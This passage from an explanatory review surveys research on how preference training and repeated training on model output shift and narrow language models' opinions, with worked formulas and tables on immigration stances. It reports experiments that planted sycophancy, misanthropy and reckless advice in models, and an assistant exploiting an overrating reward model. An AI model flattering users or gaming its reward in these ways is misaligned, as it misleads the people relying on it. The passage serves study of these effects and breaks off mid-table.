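The team attributes PPO's stability to its penalty, which keeps the model near its reference, and in their tests a heavier penalty did reduce drift. But the penalty can't fully explain the stability, because the main PPO runs used a weight of only 0.05, which would permit enormous changes under the formula. The PPO and SimPO runs also used a learning rate twenty times lower than the DPO runs, which may have limited their drift. For DPO, the team reports that a smaller β led to less drift, the opposite of what the formula predicts for completed training, so the runs were probably far from the end point it describes.

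PPO also moved stances a good deal in models fine-tuned on Alpaca, raising opposition to progressive economic policy by 54 points when the chosen answers opposed it. PPO's apparent resistance may therefore depend on the model's starting point. However, the published changes for Llama and Qwen are identical in these results, so at least one set must be a mistake, and it is unclear which model the 54-point rise belongs to.

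A labeler's example answers probably influence a successor's opinions more than its rankings do, at least with preference data like UltraFeedback. Rankings have a strong effect when the answers in a pair take opposite sides, but two answers sampled from one assistant may often agree, especially after fine-tuning has narrowed its range of opinions. A developer that deliberately generates contrasting pairs to teach a set of values would create the conditions in which DPO moved these models most.

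### Variety lost at each stage of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released copies of its Olmo 3 models from each stage of training, which allows a similar comparison across a complete pipeline. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

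| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference stage (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Standard assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning for the assistant version started from the reasoning version's fine-tuned model, so its 38% loss already includes the recovery that came with more varied data. Both versions ended with about a third of the original variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affects when and how abruptly a model loses variety, while how much variety remains at the end may depend more on the training method.

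Consistent with the formula, DPO removed much more variety from the assistant version, whose answers still varied, than from the reasoning version, whose answers had already converged. The reinforcement stage is harder to reconcile with the formula. It had no penalty for straying, which in the two-answer example would leave only the best-scoring answer, yet the reasoning version became slightly more varied. This is probably because its rewards depended on verifiable results, so many different answers could earn the same score, whereas a reward model gives almost every answer a different score.

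Models that skipped the earlier stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning preserved variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning version. On PRISM prompts, a judge model preferred answers from the reasoning and assistant versions to the base model's more than 80% of the time. Some of the lost variety was therefore poor writing that few users would miss, though the judge model could also have penalised unpopular views.

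The reasoning version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM prompts, more than its 62% average loss at the fine-tuning stage. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the two labelers that wrote most of its example answers can't represent the range of views such prompts call for. That is plausible, but the Olmo versions also differ in the format and purpose of their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of labelers.

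It is also unclear how much of the 78% was a loss of opinions. Like word overlap, this measure can rate two answers as similar even when they argue for opposite policies. The researchers therefore used another program to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, contradictions still outweighed agreements for the reasoning version but not for the assistant version, which suggests the assistant's positions had converged along with its phrasing.

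Karouzos and colleagues doubt that the reasoning version's remaining contradictions show that it kept several viewpoints, because they could not tell real plurality from incoherence. A model might contradict itself by arguing for admitting more immigrants in one answer and fewer in the next. It might also do so because it is unreliable, saying in one answer that immigration lowers wages and in another that it raises them. Classifying each answer's stance, as Bhatia and colleagues did, would help separate these cases. A drop in average distance also doesn't show which view disappeared, and Karouzos and colleagues say that finding out would require tests of particular perspectives.

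### Whose ratings set the target

All of these methods pull a model toward some set of labels, so the outcome also depends on who supplied the labels and how the developer combined them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers.

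Some of the disagreement was between groups of raters. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Conservatives rated them as roughly 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

The team then used DPO to train seven kinds of model, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the team's measure. Models trained on liberals' ratings were more emotionally aware than those trained on conservatives', by 0.049, and those trained on White participants' ratings more so than those trained on Black participants', by 0.046. In each comparison, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model. The differences were small,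 and agreement within each group was low (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so many members' ratings differed from their group's average.

The format of the ratings and the training algorithm often mattered more than whose ratings were used. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained model, but converting those ratings to a binary choice cut the reduction to 0.198. When the team trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

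The way the team handled disagreement had the largest effect of the choices about ratings:

| Treatment of several ratings for one answer | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority verdict | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does. The advantage of keeping every rating therefore probably doesn't come mainly from the extra training examples. The degree of disagreement apparently carried useful information that a majority vote discards. Keeping only unanimous cases, which discards even more, was by far the least effective choice.

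These results don't establish that preserving dissent gives a model a wider range of opinions, because Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political stance or variety. They also relied on GPT-4o mini for the scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores could still reflect some groups' idea of a toxic answer more than others'. A model trained on every rating might have become less toxic and also more uniform in its views on immigration, and this experiment would not have detected that.

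## What the mathematics of repeated training predicts

Theorists have studied loops in which a model writes answers, a rater or labeler selects among them, and the next model learns from the selected answers. For a contested question, their results range from near-total agreement to a slant that fades. Much depends on what stays the same across generations: the selection scores, the starting model, or the expectations each model brings to its data.

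### Selection by a fixed score

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, held the scores fixed. In their loop, a model writes K answers, and a rater picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score. The next model trains only on the picks and learns their mix exactly. When K is large, the share of each answer x changes by

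$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ under } p_t}$$

With two positions, A and B, each generation therefore multiplies the odds of A by the same factor. After t generations,

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times e^{t\,(r(A)-r(B))}$$

This is the one-round formula from the previous section with β = 1/t, so ten generations of gentle selection give the same result as a single round with β = 0.1.

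Suppose a model argues for higher admissions in 60% of its answers, and those answers score 0.2 higher than opposing ones. With that gap, a pro-admission answer wins only 55% of paired comparisons. Their share still reaches 80% after five generations, 92% after ten and 99% after twenty. The share never rises by more than five points in one generation, so a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor might not notice the change.

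The loop runs more slowly when the rater sees fewer candidates. With two at a time, as in ordinary preference data, the same model takes ten generations to reach 81%. Ferbach and colleagues point out that selecting among K candidates can multiply an answer's share by at most K in one generation, so a small K limits how far the mix can shift.

They also proved that, in the long run, only the highest-scoring answers survive. Answers that tie for the highest score keep their starting proportions, so if a labeler scored both sides of the immigration question equally, a 60–40 split would not change. Exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties take a long time to resolve. A score gap of 0.001 would need about 2,200 generations to turn an even split into 90–10.

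Repeated training can also make two-sided answers dominant. Suppose 48% of a model's answers argue for higher admissions, 32% argue for lower and 20% set out both cases, and the two-sided answers score 0.2 higher than the rest. After twenty generations, 93% of the answers are two-sided. The entropy of the model's default stance has fallen sharply, but the typical answer covers more positions than before. Refusals could become dominant in the same way if the labeler slightly preferred them.

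The collapse can happen even when raters disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) added random variation to the scores to represent differences in taste. The answers with the highest average value of e^r, where r is the varied score, still replaced the others.

However, they drew the variation separately for each candidate, so a dissenting rater in this model doesn't consistently want lower admissions. Suppose instead that 60% of raters always score the pro-admission answer higher by a gap g, the other 40% always score it lower by g, and everyone's picks enter the training data. With many candidates per pick, the minority position survives if g exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a gap of 1, the mix settles at about 72% pro-admission answers and 28% opposing ones. A single labeler provides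 no dissenters to sustain the minority position.

### Adding human data to every generation

Developers rarely train only on a model's own output. Zhao and colleagues let a fixed fraction α of each generation's data come from a reference source, such as human writing, that never changes:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\times(\text{share of } x \text{ among the picks})$$

With many candidates per pick, the loop settles where

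$$p_*(x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,Q(x)/c}$$

Here Q(x) is the average of e^r across raters, and c is the average of Q over the final mix of answers. The table shows the formula's results for a human source that splits 60–40 and a score gap of 0.2.

| Human share of each generation's data | Where the pro-admission share settles | Least the other side can fall to, for any gap |
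|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 83% | 4% |
| 50% | 64% | 20% |

The last column follows from the update rule. Selection doesn't change the human portion, so the minority position always keeps at least α times its share of the human data. In the 50% row, the slant grows by four points and then stops.

Human data also makes the end state less sensitive to the scores. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, small changes in the scores have only small effects when training includes human data. They showed that without it, even a tiny change, such as one that breaks a tie, can completely change the outcome.

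Those conditions are strict when K is small. The proof that the loop settles requires a human share above (K−1)/K, which is more than half for pairs and more than three quarters for sets of four. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below that. With pairs and exactly half human data, the proof doesn't apply, but direct calculation for the two-position example shows that the loop still settles, at 62%. The conditions are therefore sufficient for stability but sometimes stricter than necessary.

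The human data also has to be relevant to the question. If half of a training set is human-written but that half is all about cooking and software, the first row of the table still applies to the model's answers about immigration.

### When each successor becomes the next labeler

Fixed scores suit a constitution that nobody edits, or a reward model that developers keep reusing. But if each successor labels data for the next model, the scores change with the labeler. The recursion below is an illustration and not a published result. It applies the one-round formula repeatedly, writing a model's stance as its log-odds L = ln(p/(1−p)), and assumes that a labeler favours each side in its marks exactly as often as in its own answers:

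$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{start}} + \frac{L_{\text{labeler}}}{\beta}$$

L_start is the stance of the model from which training begins. The developer can start each generation from its predecessor, from the same slanted model, or from a neutral model. The table shows the pro-admission share after five generations when the first labeler splits 60–40.

| Where each successor starts | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
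|---|---|---|---|
| From its predecessor | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| From the same 60–40 model | 69% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| From a neutral model | 50% | 60% | over 99.9% |

With β at 2, the effect of the same labeler depends on which model each generation's training starts from. If training starts from the predecessor, the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so the slant compounds. If it starts from the 60–40 model each time, the slant grows at first but levels off at 69%, where the labeler adds as much slant as the return to 60–40 removes. If it starts from a neutral model each time, the log-odds halve each generation and the slant fades.

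When training restarts each generation, a slant levels off or fades if β is above 1. At exactly 1, the neutral restart preserves the original 60–40 split indefinitely, while the slanted restart adds another 0.41 to the log-odds each generation. Below 1, restarting no longer prevents compounding.

The boundary moves if a labeler's marks are more lopsided than its answers. For example, if a labeler gives one answer 60% of the time but favors it in 69% of its marks, the log-odds about double, so a β of 2 acts like a β of 1. If the developer records only the labeler's more probable choice, even a large β gives little protection.

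*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a published version of the loop in which each model's training continues from its predecessor. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, and the current model also serves as the reference model. Each update raises every answer's probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used above.) With a power of 1.5, a 60–40 split becomes 65–35 after one update and 71–29 after two.

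Fu and colleagues present this sharpening as a benefit. They measure a model's lack of confidence by the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer, which is 1.67 for a 60–40 split and 1 for complete certainty. They prove that the influence of the first model's low confidence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They count an update as a failure on any prompt where the updated model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less.

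That standard is sensible for arithmetic, since a model that gives different answers to the same sum is unreliable. Applied to positions on immigration, it would count an evenly divided model as a failure and a model with a single stance as a success. The paper doesn't discuss contested questions, and its theorems concern single texts, so they apply to positions only if each position behaves like one text.

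Self-labeling is more complicated in practice. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which each model scores its own answers by following a written judging prompt, and the next round of training uses direct preference optimization based on those scores. The paper reports that models improved at both following instructions and judging, but predicts that the gains will level off in realistic settings. Unlike the log-probability reward, a judging prompt could favor answers other than the ones the model is most likely to write.

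### Chains that return to the learner's prior

Cognitive scientists made a different prediction while studying how languages pass between generations. In *iterated learning*, one person learns from examples, then produces examples for the next person, who does the same. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which people studied a cloud of points scattered around a falling line and redrew it from memory for the next person. After nine repetitions, the points lay along a rising line.

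Griffiths and Kalish proved why this can happen when the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they start with prior probabilities for each hypothesis and update them correctly on the evidence. Each learner t sees data d, draws a hypothesis h from its updated probabilities, and uses h to generate data for the next learner. The chance of moving from hypothesis i to hypothesis j in one generation is

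$$P_{ij} = \sum_{d} P(d \mid h_i)\,P(h_j \mid d)$$

If all learners share the same prior and see the same number of examples, the probability that the last learner in a long chain holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of the first labeler's opinion.

A small example shows how long "eventually" can take. Suppose a learner considers two ways of answering the immigration question: arguing for higher admissions 80% of the time or 20% of the time. It gives the 80% pattern a prior probability of 30% and the 20% pattern 70%. The first labeler in the chain follows the 80% pattern. The table gives the chance that a later learner does too.

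| Generation | One example passed on | Ten examples passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 96% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 50 | 30% | 34% |

With one example per generation, the prior takes over almost at once. With ten, the original slant is still more likely than not to remain after ten generations. Chazelle and Wang proved that a slowly growing number of examples can preserve the original slant forever. By their formula, preserving it with 95% probability in this case would take about 55 examples in the first generation and 106 in the hundredth. A labeler that writes thousands of answers about immigration could therefore keep its slant far longer than the classic theorem suggests.

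A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is the set of tendencies it brings from pretraining. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that starting each generation from the same base model resembles a chain of learners with a shared prior, because only the data passes from one generation to the next. If so, the chain should drift toward the base model's tendencies. Those may well be diverse, in which case converging on them would not be narrowing. Two companies' chains could also end up in different places because their base models differ, much as Christian and colleagues' Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models did after identical training.

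The theorem applies only loosely to language models. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier work extended it to them by assuming that learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian updating. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. Guo and colleagues answer that similar dynamics appear in learners that are not Bayesian, but those learners may not reach the same end state.

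### Rare views and small samples

A view can also disappear by chance, even if no one disfavours it. If 1% of a model's immigration answers defend open borders, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A successor that copied such a sample exactly would lose the view for good. If each generation copied a fresh sample of 100 answers from the one before, the view would have more than an 80% chance of disappearing within ten generations.

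Biologists call this process genetic drift, and *Neutral evolution* (2011) applies the same mathematics to the way languages change. In its Bayesian version, the outcome also depends on learners' prior expectations. Some priors favour consistent usage, which speeds up the loss of variants, while others favour variation.

With a sample of 1,000 answers, the chance of missing a view that appears in 1% of answers falls to about 1 in 23,000 per generation. A successor that starts from a base model also retains arguments that its fine-tuning data leaves out, so it may still express a view that has no examples in that data. Views are more likely to be lost by chance in long chains of models that train on small samples and never return to a more varied model.

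### The Alignment Game

More than one party selects the outputs used to train commercial models. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two of these parties, an Owner and the Public. The Owner selects answers for training, and the Public then selects among the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them. The Public's selections join the pool of data for the next generation, and the original human data's share of the pool shrinks toward zero.

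Each side has a set of answers that it scores highest, and the paper derives a different outcome depending on how the two sets relate:

| The two sides' favourite answers | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites, in their starting proportions |
| Overlapping | Only the favourites that both sides share |
| Entirely different | The Owner's favourites, narrowed to those the Public likes best |

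Suppose the Owner rates balanced essays and refusals joint highest, while the Public rates balanced essays and pro-admission essays joint highest. The model ends up writing only balanced essays, because both favour them. If the Public's only favourite is instead the pro-admission essay, the two share no favourite, and the model ends up with whichever of the Owner's two favourites the Public dislikes less.

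The last row depends on how strongly the Public's choices feed into the next model. If they feed in fully and both sides choose among many candidates, each generation multiplies the odds by the Owner's factor and the Public's, in either order, so the answer with the highest combined score wins. Suppose the Owner scores the balanced essay 1.0 and the pro-admission essay 0.9, and the Public scores them 0 and 1. The pro-admission essay wins by 1.9 to 1.0, even though the Owner prefers the balanced one. Under the same assumptions, the Owner could reverse the result by exaggerating its scores, which conflicts with the paper's theorem that neither side gains from misreporting its preferences.

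The paper's experiment with GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, used response length in place of opinions. When the two sides preferred different lengths, the responses settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result could be evidence for or against the Owner's advantage.

Its best-known result is an impossibility theorem. When the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

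- **Full coverage:** answers that only one side favours keep a lasting share of the output.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two sides' scores leaves the outcome unchanged.
- **Independence from the start:** the outcome doesn't depend on the first model's mix of answers.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must decide which of the three to give up. But their convergence results suggest that designers have less choice than that, because full coverage fails whenever the favourites differ. If the sets of favourites overlap, only the overlap remains, and if they don't, the Public's favourites disappear. Giving up symmetry or independence would not bring them back.

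The theorem covers only loops in which the share of human data shrinks to nothing. If human writing instead keeps a fixed share of every generation, the version in which the two sides' scores add together has all three properties at once. Each position that appears in the human writing keeps a guaranteed minimum share, swapping the two sides changes nothing, and, by Zhao and colleagues' result, the end state does not depend on the first model. However, the outcome depends heavily on the human data, so whoever chooses that data gains much of the power that the Owner had before.

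### Scores that change with the model

Falahati and colleagues assume that both sides' preferences never change, which they list as a limitation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In their model, users' preferences move partway toward the generative model's average output after each generation, and the updated preferences guide the next selection.

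In the immigration example, suppose raters' preferences match the model's mix exactly after each generation, so the score gap equals the pro-admission share minus the other share. The gap still starts at 0.2 but widens as the model shifts. The pro-admission share reaches 93% after five generations, compared with 80% when the gap stays fixed.

Changing preferences also affect which side wins. When scores are fixed, the higher-scoring position wins as long as it is present at the start. But Wei and colleagues proved that if preferences follow the model, any sufficiently distinct answer can become the only one left, provided the model and its users begin close enough to it. Two companies could therefore use the same procedure on the same question and end up with models that each take a single stance, opposite to the other's.

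With enough human data, repeated training again leads to a single end state, whatever the starting point, but the proof applies only when the share of human data is high. If no two answers differ in score by more than 0.2, human data must make up at least 88% of each generation's training data for the guarantee to hold. In the team's main experiment, where preferences were much stronger, less than one part in ten billion of the data could be model-written.

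The experiment was far more stable than that. The team repeatedly retrained an image generator that initially produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal shares. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and all the training data came from the generator, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 generations. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over. When 90% of the training images were real, the shares stayed close to equal in both cases. But preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output per generation, so these runs mostly test strong, nearly fixed preferences. The team reports that faster adaptation changed how fast preferences drifted but not the lock-in.

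Reward models can shift too, because developers retrain them on the current assistant's answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the assistant then influences its own future scores. Standard training ignores that influence and rewards the assistant for answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce the error. In their simulations, this happened most readily when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

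The theory assumes a true measure of how useful an answer is, and errors are judged against it. No such measure exists for the right level of immigration. The closest equivalent to an error would be a reward model that misjudges how the public is divided, for example by treating a 60–40 split as 80–20, and then gets little training data that could correct it.

### Training that falls short of the target

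The convergence theorems of Ferbach, Zhao, Falahati and their colleagues also assume that each new model reproduces its target mix exactly. Real preference training often falls well short of this, as it did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, so repeated rounds would change models more slowly than the theorems predict.

Imperfect training can also speed up narrowing. When two positions score equally, random errors can still shift their proportions, and in a loop without human data nothing restores the original mix. The formulas for the immigration question include only selection among immigration answers, but in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments general-purpose chat data also shifted those answers. A labeler's habits on thousands of unrelated prompts could therefore shift the answers toward either position by more than a score gap of 0.2 on the contested prompts would.

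## What experiments over successive generations have found

Several teams have trained successive models, each on its predecessor's output, in one case for 20 generations. The evidence that traits grow stronger with each generation comes mostly from leanings that models already had, while the best evidence against this comes from traits that researchers planted deliberately.

### Planted traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of seven traits and tracked that trait across generations. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a gushing mystical tone that the team calls "bliss", a tendency to give reckless advice, and pessimism about Nvidia shares.

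The team gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of model-written examples. The model then answered questions about everyday problems such as work and health, and its answers became the next generation's training data. Each generation started again from the original model, so a trait could carry over only through the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model trained to have it.

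The traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the team introduced it with 24 examples and passed on 30 or 40 answers per generation. With 26 starting examples, it fell nearly to zero by the sixth generation. Bliss held roughly steady when the team passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in other runs it lasted 20 generations without growing.

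The team ran a similar test with free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pretraining on web text written by earlier models. The test used four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the most striking cases, each generation learned from only 30 documents. With 50 documents, the traits stayed level or faded.

The growth in the chat experiments was also hard to repeat. When the team reran those cases from the same first model with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of them involving hopelessness. When the team retrained the first model as well, the trait grew in 1 of 170. This looks a lot like chance. In a batch of 30 answers, a few unusually strong ones can change what the next model learns, but in a batch of 1,000 they mostly average out.

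### When preference training continues from the previous weights

The traits grew much more reliably when models were trained on preference pairs with DPO. In every pair, the preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each generation continued from its predecessor's weights. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes nearly to the maximum score. Misanthropy grew moderately, and reckless advice barely grew.

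When each generation restarted from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. Only one combination of settings, a constant learning rate with a large dataset, raised a trait's score, and the score stopped rising after the second generation.

Continuing from old weights wasn't enough on its own to make the trait grow. The team found no significant growth when it repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting. A model that copies its predecessor perfectly keeps the trait at the same strength, and an imperfect copy tends to lose some of it. But these preference pairs push a model past its predecessor, because they reward whatever separates the newest model from the original. In the continuing runs, the reference model was also the previous generation, so the penalty for moving away from it no longer pulled the model back toward the original. The log-odds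 formulas in the previous section predict the same contrast between continuing and restarting.

The quality of the text usually fell as traits grew. Under supervised fine-tuning, the model with the highest score for superstitious optimism wrote little except lucky emojis. Preference training did less damage. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of those answers as coherent, but the sentences became very short, as in "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Roe and colleagues think the loss of coherence naturally limits the growth of traits, since a developer would notice a model that writes only emojis. They worry most about continual preference training because a model can change a good deal and still appear to work.

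The team also measured how many plausible next words the models were choosing among. In the preference runs where superstitious optimism grew, that number rose too, except where the text became incoherent. A tendency can therefore grow stronger while the wording becomes less predictable, which is another reason not to use variety of wording as a measure of variety of opinion.

None of the seven traits is an ordinary political or moral stance. Misanthropy comes closest, but it is a general attitude, not a position on a question that divides the public. Pessimism about Nvidia is a specific opinion, but the team considered pessimism about one company too narrow to plausibly pass through many generations, so it had GPT-4o-mini score general caution instead. A view on immigration might also be too narrow, at least if the training data consists of advice on everyday problems.

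Another limitation is that the preference pairs favored the newest model by design, so no person or labeler compared the answers. The experiment simulates users who always prefer the latest version, and the team concedes that real users might stop doing so once a trait became extreme. The results show that steady pressure in one direction can compound, but not whether a labeler with a mild view on immigration would apply such pressure.

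### Political lean in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied political leaning directly, but in a very weak model, GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among outlets rated left, centre and right. The model then wrote its own version of each article, those versions trained the next model, and the process continued for ten generations. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labeled each generation's output as left, centre or right.

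The original GPT-2 already produced few left-leaning articles, with 47.9% in the centre and 46.8% leaning right. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and it climbed to 67.6% in the sixth generation before levelling off. The centre share stayed at around 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared.

One of the original articles, from NBC News, was about why Donald Trump would struggle to soften his position on immigration. From the first fine-tuned model onward, the rewritten versions used the word "illegal" instead of "undocumented" for immigrants. By the fourth generation, the text mostly praised Trump's character.

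Two features of the experiment probably exaggerated the shift. First, the models always chose the most probable next token, which can turn a slight lean into a uniform one. Recording only a labeler's more probable choice has the same effect. Second, the text became badly repetitive. The first fine-tuned model's version of the NBC article repeats "You are going to do it humanely" seven times in a row, and the classifier rated that version as centrist with over 99% confidence. The classifier learned from real journalism, so it may not be reliable on text like this.

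Adding human-written articles mostly fixed the problem. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the real articles, the right-leaning share in the tenth generation was 41.9%. Keeping all the earlier training data gave a similar share, 42.7%.

In a second experiment, the team began with only centre-rated articles. The centre share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, and adding real articles did not prevent the rise. All the real articles were centre-rated, so adding them should push the model further toward the centre, though the team treats the result as a failure of the remedy. Human data seems to have worked here much as the theory predicts, by pulling the model toward whatever mix of views the data contains.

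### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared how restarting and continuing affected a social bias that the model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 occupations. Each of the next five generations trained on biographies written by the one before. In the main version of the experiment, each biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one and the model wrote the rest, so nearly half of the text was still human-written.

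The researchers measured bias in two ways. For the occupation gap, the model read a real biography and chose between two related jobs, such as nurse and physician. The gap measures how much the model's accuracy differs between men and women who do the same job. The stereotype score, from a benchmark called SoFA, measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on the gender it mentions. The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to check general ability.

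| Generation | Occupation gap, continue | Occupation gap, restart | Stereotype score, continue | Stereotype score, restart | MMLU, continue | MMLU, restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 39.5% | 40.3% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 35.5% | 39.9% |
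| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 33.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 32.1% | 39.1% |

Both measures of bias rose in the first generation, while the exam score barely changed. This supports the paper's main claim that bias can grow before ordinary tests show any damage. In a control model that kept training on the human biographies, the occupation gap stayed at about 11 to 13.

It is less clear whether the bias compounds. The stereotype score doubled over five generations when training continued from the previous weights, but fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.8 when training restarted, as expected if restarting limits growth. The occupation gap, however, jumped once and then fluctuated in both versions.

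The pattern also broke down when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. In the continuing version, the occupation gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, while the restarting version ended at 18.9. By then the continuing model had become much worse overall, scoring 24.6% on MMLU, so its smaller gap may only mean that it made more mistakes about both men and women.

### Rare forms of language

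Guo and colleagues tracked grammar, not opinions, over ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each generation, they started again from the base model and trained it on up to 50,000 passages written by the previous generation.

Rare forms disappeared first. For LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43%, with uncommon ones such as "wrung" replaced by "wringed" by the third generation. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while plain grammatical patterns lasted nearly nine.

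The experiment shows that restarting from the base model and training on a lot of data do not guarantee that variety survives, though it does not establish that rare opinions disappear in the same order. A trait's average strength, which Roe and colleagues measured, could hold steady while less common ways of answering disappear.

The team also tested filters. In one condition, a larger model scored the passages for how well they conveyed information, and only the top 70% went into training. This limited the loss of irregular verbs to 15%. It also preserved the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning. Without a filter, that link strengthened at first and then collapsed, and keeping a random 70% did not preserve it. So a scoring model can protect a valuable feature of the data if it selects for that feature. But whether an argument for lower immigration counts as high quality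 is partly a matter of opinion, so on contested questions a filter like this could add a slant.

### Chains that learn from examples in a prompt

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues studied successive generations without retraining any weights. In one task, a model sees examples of objects that do or don't switch on a light, infers a rule, and writes new examples for the next model. They ran this task on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B, and report that their experiments support their theory's predictions.

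Ren and colleagues' theory predicts a narrower outcome than the return to the learners' prior described in the previous section. It assumes that each model picks its most probable rule instead of drawing one at random. The chain then ends on one rule, normally the one with the highest prior probability among those that later checks allow, and even a rule that was only slightly less probable at the start disappears. If a model's prior gave 60% probability to arguing for higher admissions and 40% to arguing for lower, the chain would end with higher admissions every time.

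That large difference depends on a single assumption, and results from a puzzle about lights are only weak evidence about politics. The same paper suggests that weight-based methods behave broadly similarly. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren and colleagues also found amplification in a DPO experiment on answer-length bias.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that trained weights differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for the results. The most notable difference is whether the original model already had the tendency.

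| Experiment | Tendency in the original model | Each generation starts from | Data per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Weak, then planted | Original model | Dozens to 1,000 examples | Mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Weak, then planted | Previous model | 40 to 160 pairs | Growing |
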